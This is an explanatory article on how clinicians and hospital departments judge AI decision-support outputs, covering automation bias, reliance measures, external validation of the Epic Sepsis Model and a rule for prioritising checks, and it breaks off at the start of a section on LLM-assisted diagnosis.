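# How clinicians check and weigh care recommendations from AI systems

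## What these systems recommend and what the clinician must judge

A decision-support system is software that takes a patient's data or a clinician's question and returns an alert, a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a recommended action. The simplest systems apply fixed rules and have run inside prescribing software for decades. The newest are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. An LLM can draft a whole care pathway, meaning the planned sequence of tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up for a patient with a given problem. A doctor, nurse or other clinician usually still decides what happens to the patient, so judging software's proposals is a growing part of clinical work.

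### Four kinds of output

A general practitioner prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol, and an on-screen alert warns that the combination can cause severe muscle damage. The software generates this rule-based alert by matching the two drug names against a table of known interactions. Gani, Litchfield and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies of general practitioners' experience with such alerts, which covered interactions, allergies and doses, among other things. The rule uses the medication and allergy lists in the record, so it has no information on whether the patient stopped taking simvastatin last month without telling the doctor, or whether the doctor has already arranged to pause it during the antibiotic course.

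A risk score turns a few facts about a patient into a probability, for example "10-year risk of heart attack or stroke: 14%". This means that roughly 14 in 100 patients with the same entries would have a heart attack or stroke within 10 years. The formula gives a weight to each entry (age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and some diagnoses), and statisticians have estimated those weights from the records of many earlier patients. Anything without a field in the formula has no effect on the score, even if a doctor would find it worrying. The score itself does not recommend treatment. If the software suggests a statin, it does so because the score is above a threshold that someone chose.

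An image classifier assigns a picture to a category. Given a mammogram, it may return "BI-RADS 4", a grade on the scale radiologists use for breast findings, which means the finding is suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. Its input is the image, sometimes with an earlier one for comparison. A classifier that takes only images doesn't have access to what the patient may have told the radiologist, such as that she has a new lump or once had an operation.

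The fourth kind is the drafted management plan. A clinician types that a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and reduced kidney function has newly developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and asks what to do. The LLM returns a one-page plan to start a blood thinner at a stated dose, control the heart rate, order a heart ultrasound and a thyroid test, and see her again in four weeks. Some of these tools are retrieval-augmented, which means they look up documents before answering and usually cite them. The input is the typed question, any documents the tool finds, and any part of the patient's record that the hospital has connected to the tool. If the question leaves out that the woman bled from a stomach ulcer in the spring, the plan may read just as smoothly, but its advice to start a blood thinner could be dangerous.

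Some of these outputs take more work to review than others. A pharmacist can confirm the drug alert's single claim in a minute, but the management plan contains a dozen claims and also implies that the patient needs nothing else.

### From producing a plan to judging one

A clinician who writes a plan takes the history, examines the patient, thinks of possible explanations, tests some of them and chooses among them. By the end, the clinician knows why each step is there and why the alternatives were rejected. A reviewer starts from the finished plan and has to work backward, asking what would have to be true of this patient for the plan to be right, and then whether it is true. The reviewer can see a wrong statement on the page, but will notice a missing test only with some idea of what the plan should contain.

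The reviewer's main advantage is access to facts the software lacks, and the review adds little if the reviewer doesn't use them. In *Practical Recommendations for Navigating Digital Tools in Hospitals*, Wosny, Strasser and colleagues (2024) asked 52 clinicians in Swiss hospitals what they would tell newcomers to digital tools. One of the ten recommendations was to keep thinking critically and use one's own knowledge. The interviews took place in 2023 and dealt mostly with record systems and similar software, but the advice also applies to AI recommendations.

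A doctor who reads each drafted plan before signing it can stop a bad plan from reaching a patient, whereas an auditor of a system that mostly runs alone checks a sample after the fact. Suppose software handles 2,000 routine prescription renewals a month and gets 2% of them, or 40, wrong. A random sample of 100 renewals will contain about two errors. The auditor can correct those two, but mainly uses them to learn about the other 38 and to judge whether the errors share a cause, whether the error rate is rising, and whether the system should keep running. How well case-by-case review protects each patient depends on the reviewer's attention, and researchers disagree over whether clinicians should do the checking at all.

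### How widely clinicians use these tools

The largest count of LLM use comes from OpenEvidence, a US platform that answers clinicians' questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research published in *JAMA* in October 2026, which covered 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. They sent about 270 million questions, just over half of them about clinical decisions. A French-language summary of the study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that 33.1% of questions concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis. It also reports that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the asker's own field. A cardiologist who asks about a rash has less knowledge to check the answer against than a dermatologist. Three of the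 study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured use but did not examine whether the answers were right or what happened to patients.

Surveys give similar results but use looser definitions. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports a November 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. The American Medical Association (AMA) announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The full survey report, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels that 81% "awareness or use" because it includes 9% who are unsure which AI applications their practice offers. The other 72% use at least one, so 72% is the better figure for use. The most common application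 was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Seventeen percent used AI to assist with diagnosis, and 88% reported at least mild concern about loss of skill.

### Four results of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow it or not, which gives four results.

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use of the system | Under-reliance |
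| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Under-reliance is the older complaint about clinical software. Gani and colleagues describe general practitioners who increasingly disregard relevant or urgent alerts, a pattern known as alert fatigue. Doctors are right to ignore the many alerts that do not apply to the patient, but after dismissing enough of these, they may well dismiss the next one unread. Over-reliance is harder for others to spot, because a clinician following wrong advice looks the same as one following right advice until the patient is harmed.

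The absence of a warning also works as advice. A prescriber who sees no warning may assume the prescription is safe, when the system gave none only because the patient's allergy was never entered in the record.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a clinician can also check wrong advice carefully, find no problem and follow it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who, while fetching a patient's medicine, noticed that the automated dispensing cabinet's screen did not match the patient's medication record, and relied on the screen. The patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of Dilantin, a seizure drug. Staff caught the error the next morning, when the patient had markedly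 low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research on how crews work with automated equipment. Autopilots removed some errors and introduced others. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious-disease consultation, cites the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues for one explanation, that people who have an automated cue put less effort into looking for other information.

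Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on automation bias and on complacency, in which an operator with several tasks stops watching the automated one closely. They argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Automation bias, they said, produces errors of omission (in clinical care, leaving out an action the patient needs) and errors of commission (taking an action that does more harm than good). They also concluded that both experts and novices show the bias, and that training or instructions do not prevent it.

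Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, then reviewed 74 studies to look for the effect, focusing on health care. They found that wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would bring the number to about 25.

Individual experiments have found far larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3%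 to 45.5%. The researchers planted the errors at a rate that a working product might never reach, so the study shows how far readers can follow bad advice but is little guide to how often they do in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study closer to ordinary care. When a machine had misread a heart tracing as atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases ended in unnecessary drug treatment.

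It is not yet clear whether LLMs make the bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* says they plausibly could, because fluent prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

### Measuring reliance

A hospital that wants to know how well its clinicians judge advice might count how often they follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out the flaw in this. When a clinician ends up agreeing with right advice, nobody can tell whether the advice changed the clinician's mind or merely matched it. Their remedy is to record an answer before the advice appears and another one after, and then to look only at the cases where exactly one party, clinician or system, was right to begin with. This gives two ratios:

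- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the clinician was first wrong and the system right, the share in which the clinician switched to the system's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the clinician was first right and the system wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Low RAIR means under-reliance and low RSR means over-reliance.

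In an invented example, a clinician works through 100 cases. The clinician and the system are both right in 60 and both wrong in 10, and the clinician changes nothing in those 70. In 20 cases the clinician is wrong at first and the system is right. The clinician switches to the system's answer in 14 of them, so RAIR is 14/20, or 70%. In the other 10 the clinician is right at first and the system is wrong. The clinician keeps the original answer in 6 of them, so RSR is 6/10, or 60%. The clinician starts with 70 right answers, gains 14, loses 4, and finishes with 80.

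A report that gave only the averages would say that accuracy rose from 70% to 80%. It would not mention the four patients for whom the clinician had the right answer and gave it up. Very different behavior can also produce the same average. Here are three clinicians facing the same 100 cases:

| Clinician | RAIR | RSR | Errors corrected | New errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 70% | 60% | 14 | 4 | 80% |
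| Always follows the system | 100% | 0% | 20 | 10 | 80% |
| Switches rarely, and only when the system is right | 50% | 100% | 10 | 0 | 80% |

A hospital's choice among the three clinicians should depend on the cases. If the corrected errors were mostly slow-healing rashes and the new errors were missed cancers, the third clinician is by far the safest. The system alone would also score 80%, so none of the three has improved on it. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard for appropriate reliance, requiring the person and system together to outperform whichever does better alone.

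Real physicians have produced numbers close to the invented ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 written questions each, first unaided and then with the answer and citations from CORA, a retrieval-augmented system. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones wrong. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%. Chanda and colleagues note that plain automation bias would produce a high RAIR and an RSR near zero, and these physicians were more selective. They still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. The RSR rests on only 48 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%, and the questions came from benchmark sets, not live patients.

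People can also reject too much good advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 members of the public to pick out fake hotel reviews with the help of software whose advice was wrong in half of the cases chosen for the study. Participants who saw the advice without any explanation kept their own correct answers against wrong advice about 72% of the time (RSR), but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice only about 30% of the time (RAIR). Their accuracy fell slightly after they saw the advice.

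Neither RAIR nor RSR covers the cases where clinician and system are both wrong, which made up 44 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study (calculated by subtraction). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists the pair as one of three main approaches and finds that work on their validity across fields is still limited. Both ratios also require the clinician's first answer, so a hospital that records only the final decision cannot calculate either.

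## Judging a system before relying on it

RAIR and RSR measure how well clinicians handle advice case by case. A department can do some of the judging earlier, before anyone relies on the system, by finding out how often its advice is right and for which patients. Six questions, taken in order, cover most of this:

1. What is the system for?
2. On which patients has anyone tested it?
3. What did the testers count as the right answer?
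4. What did they find?
5. Has anyone tested it in this hospital?
6. What has changed since those tests?

Researchers have tested the Epic Sepsis Model often enough to illustrate all six. It estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, whose record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the first version in 2018 and the second in 2022. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and that more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1.

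### Purpose and patients

A hospital buying a sepsis alert has to decide what the alert is for before it can tell which performance figure matters. If the alert is meant to send a nurse to the bedside because sepsis is likely within 12 hours, staff at the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied would have to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in that time. If the hospital only wants to pick patients for a watchlist that lasts the rest of the stay, staff using the same model would have to evaluate between 4 and 8.

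A good result in one group of patients may not carry over to another. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected 22 external tests of Epic's prediction models and compared them by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. Epic's readmission model, which predicts unplanned returns to hospital, reached 0.76 among general inpatients at one Duke hospital. Among Duke patients taking intravenous antibiotics outside the hospital, it reached 0.51, barely better than chance.

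The sepsis model's performance also varies, with version 1's AUROC ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in the same review. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, which makes it harder to pick out the patients who are about to develop sepsis.

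### What counted as the right answer

An accuracy figure measures how closely a system's output matches what the testers accepted as the truth. No single blood test settles whether a patient has sepsis, for example, so the testers have to choose a definition.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its information sheet for version 1 of its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients and got 0.63. One of them, Karandeep Singh, explained the gap to Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognizing patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team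 used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

The choice of sepsis definition still matters with version 2. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The number of visits with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis from about 6% to 11%.

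The definition of sepsis can also depend on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues' definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than infection, the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated does not count as a missed case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the new alerts did not distort the count much.

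Drafted management plans have no agreed definition, so tests of them, such as the NOHARM benchmark, have to use doctors' judgments as the standard.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Four measures appear in most reports:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged.
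- **Positive predictive value** is the share of the system's positive alerts that are correct.
- **Calibration** is how closely the stated risks match what happens. If a system gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition.

A clinician who receives an alert mostly needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, but sales material often gives sensitivity and specificity instead. The 2021 Michigan test illustrates the conversion. Patel and colleagues list its results as 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity in 38,455 hospitalizations, of which 6.6% involved sepsis. With that rate rounded to 7%, 700 of every 10,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 33% of them, or 231. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 9,300 patients without sepsis, or 1,581. The positive predictive value is therefore 231 out of 1,812 alerts, or about 13%.

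| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 231 | 1,581 | 1,812 |
| **No alert** | 469 | 7,719 | 8,188 |
| **Total** | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,812 alerts, 231 are correct, or about 13%. (The study reported 12%, and the calculation gives the same if it starts from a sepsis rate of 6.6%.) The share is this low despite a specificity of 83% because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 13 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

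The bottom half of the table shows that the model misses 469 of the 700 patients with sepsis. A patient with no alert still has a 5.7% chance of sepsis (469 out of 8,188), only slightly below the 7% chance before checking for an alert. The absence of an alert therefore gives a nurse almost no reason to be reassured.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 4% of alerts would be right on a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, and about 33% where 20% do. A department therefore can't copy another hospital's figure without knowing how common sepsis is there.

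A hospital can trade false positives for missed cases, or the reverse, by moving the alert threshold. Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying that a higher threshold with fewer false positives would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is a fair point about workload, but at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed.

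The same threshold can perform very differently in patients of different ages. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 in three Boston-area hospitals with the threshold at 25 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Among patients under 34, the model caught only 35% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged about 1% of patients without sepsis. Among those over 69, it caught 67% of cases but wrongly flagged almost a third of patients without sepsis.

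A system can rank patients in the right order and still be poorly calibrated. If it doubled every patient's true risk, its AUROC would not change, but a doctor who treats at a stated risk of 10% would be treating people whose real risk was 5%. Some scores are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from the sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk, and the share of correct alerts did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

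### What later tests of the sepsis model found

The 2021 figures describe version 1 at one hospital. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits, after four health systems had each adjusted the model to their own past patients. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then compared its other performance measures.

| Health system | Threshold needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
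|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. With sensitivity held at 60%, 13% to 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, depending on the site, compared with 7% to 14% of version 1's. A hospital like Michigan would catch well under 60% of its cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

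The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who had no blood count and met the definition of sepsis by the end of that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%.

Tuttle and colleagues found that the way alerts are counted can change how well a model appears to perform. Most studies count by patient, checking whether the model's highest score for each patient was right. By that method, 14.5% of alerts were right, or about six false alerts for each true one. Tuttle and colleagues then checked the predictions hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to how staff see them. Only 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for each true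 one. They also simulated muting the alert for eight hours after it fires, a common remedy for alert fatigue. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts caused later ones to be muted just as sepsis approached. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, and it does, but a hospital that plans to use it should test the model with muting on, since staff will use that version.

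None of these studies shows that the alert saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44%. They consider that study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which are less often fatal anyway.

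### Local tests and later changes

Vendors' performance figures sometimes hold up in outside tests. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's general deterioration score had an average AUROC of 0.79 there, close to the 0.80 in Epic's own tests, but its end-of-life index averaged 0.76, against Epic's 0.89. A hospital could not have told from Epic's documents which figure would hold up, and results for every model varied widely from site to site.

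In 2025, 74% of US hospitals with predictive AI had models from the company that supplies their record system, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reported from the same data that 82% of those hospitals had evaluated their AI for accuracy and 74% for bias, but these figures include hospitals that checked only some of their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that 70.7% checked all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024 and 56.9% did so for bias.

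Even a good local test goes out of date. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model uses a different statistical method from version 1, and hospitals can train it on their own records, so two hospitals that say they use "the Epic model" may be running different formulas. A new laboratory machine, a change in the mix of patients or a new threshold can also make old results misleading. It helps to ask the vendor which version produced the figures in the brochure and whether the hospital will get the same one.

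### Why experience with a tool is a poor test

These questions still matter after a clinician has worked with a tool for a year, because one person's experience contains few cases and leaves out the most informative ones.

With an alert that is right 13% of the time, a doctor who answers ten alerts has about a one-in-four chance of finding no sepsis and about a one-in-eight chance of finding three or more cases, so two colleagues on the same ward can honestly reach opposite opinions of the system. Both are unlikely to learn much about the patients the model missed, because when an unflagged patient develops sepsis, nothing on the screen shows that the model failed to alert. Treatment also makes it harder to judge the alerts that do appear, because if a flagged patient receives antibiotics and stays well, the alert may have been false or the antibiotics may have worked.

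Clinicians also tend to judge a tool by whether it agrees with them. For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems for In-Hospital Deterioration*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers who worked with CONCERN, a tool that marks each patient green, yellow or red for the risk of getting worse. The clinicians' trust generally rose when the color matched their own impression and fell when it did not, though some treated the color as one piece of information among many and did not mind a mismatch. Using one's own impression is sensible when deciding about a patient, but it is a circular test of the tool, because the tool gets credit for repeating what the clinician already thinks and loses credit in the cases where it might have caught a mistake.

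### Two experiments with false labels

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) removed most of these obstacles. They showed physicians every patient's outcome at once, but most of them still did not learn that an AI system's labels were wrong.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience imagined treating a rare, invented disease with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had supposedly labeled 30 of them highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) through 50 (moderately effective) to 100 (completely effective).

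The labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it, so the drug accounted for 50 recoveries (70 − 20) in every 100 treated patients. The correct rating for both groups was therefore 50.

The physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated the drug 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

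Physicians helped to hide the label's error by using the label to decide whom to treat. On average, a physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates built into the task, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and about 14 in the second. Anyone comparing the two groups would conclude that the label was right, although the whole gap came from the physician's own choices. To see the error, the physician had to compare recovery across the two groups separately for treated patients (70% in both groups) and untreated patients (20% in both). But only about three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated, which is far too few to show what happens without the drug, since half the time none of three such patients would recover.

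The second experiment makes it doubtful that the seemingly correct rating of 51 for the other group reflected the evidence. Vinas and colleagues gave 118 physicians the same task with a useless drug. 70% of patients recovered with it and 70% without it, so the correct rating was 70 − 70 = 0. The physicians treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

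The evidence was easier to find this time, because a typical physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. Treating by label still produced more apparent successes in the first group, where about 16 patients took the drug and recovered, than in the second, where about 8 did. A physician who remembers those successes and forgets the recoveries without the drug will believe that the drug works, and that it works better for the first group. The ratings fit this explanation, since physicians who gave a group more doses tended to rate the drug higher for that group, but that correlation can't prove it.

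In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes toward AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability had a detectable effect on how often they gave the drug.

The task was much simpler than medicine, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient history and could only treat or not treat. Nobody told them whether the AI system had passed any tests, and following a label is reasonable when no other information is available. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference, but argue that the final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. No group saw the same labels attributed to a human source. An earlier study by the same team found the same pattern in members of the public without presenting the labels as AI output, so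 the effect may come from labels in general. The experiments also don't measure how often doctors on a ward are misled.

### What a department can do instead

A department can collect the comparisons that no single clinician sees. The best time to start is before launch, by running the system with its scores hidden from staff. Dutta and colleagues did this for more than five months. Because no clinician saw the scores, they could not influence treatment in ways that made them appear more accurate. The team also read 35 random patient records to confirm that their computer queries were identifying sepsis correctly, which takes little enough work for a small department to do. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary of recommendations from two US health care bodies, adds that hospitals should ask vendors for bias data and for a model card, a short document on how the developer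 built and tested the model.

Once the system is live, an audit has to include patients it did not flag. Suppose a department has the 10,000 patients in the table above but does not know who had sepsis. It reads the records of 200 flagged patients and finds 26 cases, then reads 200 unflagged records and finds 11. At those rates, the system caught about 236 cases among the 1,812 flagged patients and missed about 450 among the 8,188 unflagged patients. The estimated sensitivity is 236 out of 686, or 34%, very close to the true 33%. If the department had read only the flagged records, it would have learned that 13% of alerts were right but nothing about the missed patients. The estimate is rough because the second sample contains only 11 cases. The true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 250 to 780, so most of any extra reading time should go to unflagged records.

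For a system that recommends a treatment, the audit should also compare patients with the same label who received the treatment with those who did not. This is harder on a ward than in the experiments because doctors tend to treat the patients who look sicker, which can make a good drug look harmful. It helps to compare patients of similar severity, and to look at similar patients from before the system arrived or from a ward that does not use it. If almost everyone with a given label gets the treatment, the department cannot tell from its own records whether the label is right and will need evidence from a trial.

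Someone has to be responsible for this work. Lam, Barras and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Australian clinicians and health-software specialists for *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction Tools*. The interviewees wanted clear responsibility for oversight, continuing audits, and a way for users to send feedback. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began to offer a voluntary certificate in the responsible use of AI (Digital Health Insights, 2026). The certificate covers a hospital's governance, safeguards, monitoring and training, so a department in a certified hospital still needs results for each tool.

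A system should be checked again after each software update, and the old version is a good baseline. When the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study switched to version 2 of the sepsis model, they kept version 1 running in the background, so the two could be compared on the same patients. For a tool that drafts plans, a department can keep a set of past cases with agreed answers and rerun them after every update. It should check which answers changed as well as the total, because a tool that gets 90 of 100 cases right both before and after an update may have fixed five minor errors and started to miss five drug interactions.

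## Deciding how closely to check a recommendation

A clinician who knows how often a system is wrong still has to decide how long to spend on each recommendation. Official guidance tends to treat all recommendations alike. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). This review takes time and attention that clinicians are already short of.

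### Why checking everything equally fails

In a hypothetical clinic, software makes 40 recommendations a day, and two of them (5%) are wrong. A doctor who spends three minutes checking each one spends two hours a day on checks. This catches at most two errors, and possibly fewer, since three minutes may be too short to spot a subtle one. The other 38 checks change nothing.

The more accurate a system is, the more checking it takes to find each error. If the error rate fell to 1%, the doctor would still spend two hours a day checking but would find an error only every two or three days, or one per five hours of checking. Few people stay alert under those conditions. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, and then miss the few errors it makes. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*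 (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) makes a similar case against relying on vigilance alone and suggests ways to design systems that help clinicians stay vigilant.

Checking every recommendation equally closely also ignores how much harm each error could do. A patient whose cholesterol test is booked three months early only has to endure a needle prick, but a wrong "no referral needed" can delay a bowel cancer diagnosis until the cancer can no longer be cured.

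### A rule for spending the time

Four things determine how much a check is worth:

- **Chance of error.** Local test results give a starting figure. It should go up if the patient is unlike those in the tests, or if the record lacks something the system needed.
- **Severity and reversibility of harm.** A doctor can stop a drug that causes a rash, but can't undo a stroke.
- **Chance of later detection.** A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose before the patient takes it. If the software wrongly advises against a test, there may be no later step at which anyone would notice.
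- **How hard the check is.** This covers the minutes it takes and the knowledge it needs.

The first three multiply together and the fourth divides the result:

value of a minute's checking = (chance of error × harm if the error stands × chance that nobody catches it later) ÷ minutes a proper check takes

The table applies this to the invented clinic. The doctor has scored harm from 1 (a badly timed blood test) to 100 (a missed cancer).

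| Recommendation | Number per day | Chance wrong | Harm score | Chance nobody catches it later | Minutes per check | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to repeat a routine blood test | 20 | 4% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 0.008 |
| Renew a long-term medicine | 12 | 2.5% | 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.06 |
| New or changed dose | 6 | 10% | 20 | 50% | 5 | 0.2 |
| No referral needed for a possible cancer symptom | 2 | 15% | 100 | 80% | 15 | 0.8 |

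The doctor should check the two referral decisions and six doses first. They account for 97% of the expected harm and take an hour to check, half the time needed to check every recommendation equally. That hour covers only about 0.9 of the day's two expected errors. The other 1.1 go through unread, and most of those are blood tests at the wrong time. The number of errors caught is the wrong measure because it makes this look like a poor result by ignoring how harmful each error is.

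All of these figures are guesses, and a real clinic's would be too, but the order can stay the same despite a fair amount of error. If a missed referral were only a fifth as bad as the doctor thought, a minute spent checking a referral would still be worth more than twice as much as a minute spent checking a renewal. The doctor should also read a few of the other 32 recommendations at random each week, because otherwise nobody will notice if the error rate among them rises.

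The fourth factor is easy to misuse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites earlier research on automation bias to report that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A tired clinician is therefore most likely to skip a hard check, even when the recommendation is dangerous. Dividing by minutes helps to order the checks, but it doesn't justify skipping one that matters. If the doctor lacks the time or knowledge for a check, a pharmacist or specialist can do it.

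The same rule applies within a single plan. For the woman in the earlier example, who has atrial fibrillation and reduced kidney function, the blood thinner dose needs to be checked first and most carefully, while the thyroid test needs only a quick look. The right dose depends on her kidney function, and the first sign of a mistake may be a serious bleed.

### How far wrong advice misleads trained physicians

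The rule assumes that a clinician who checks properly will find the error. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who knew that LLMs make mistakes and had time to check.

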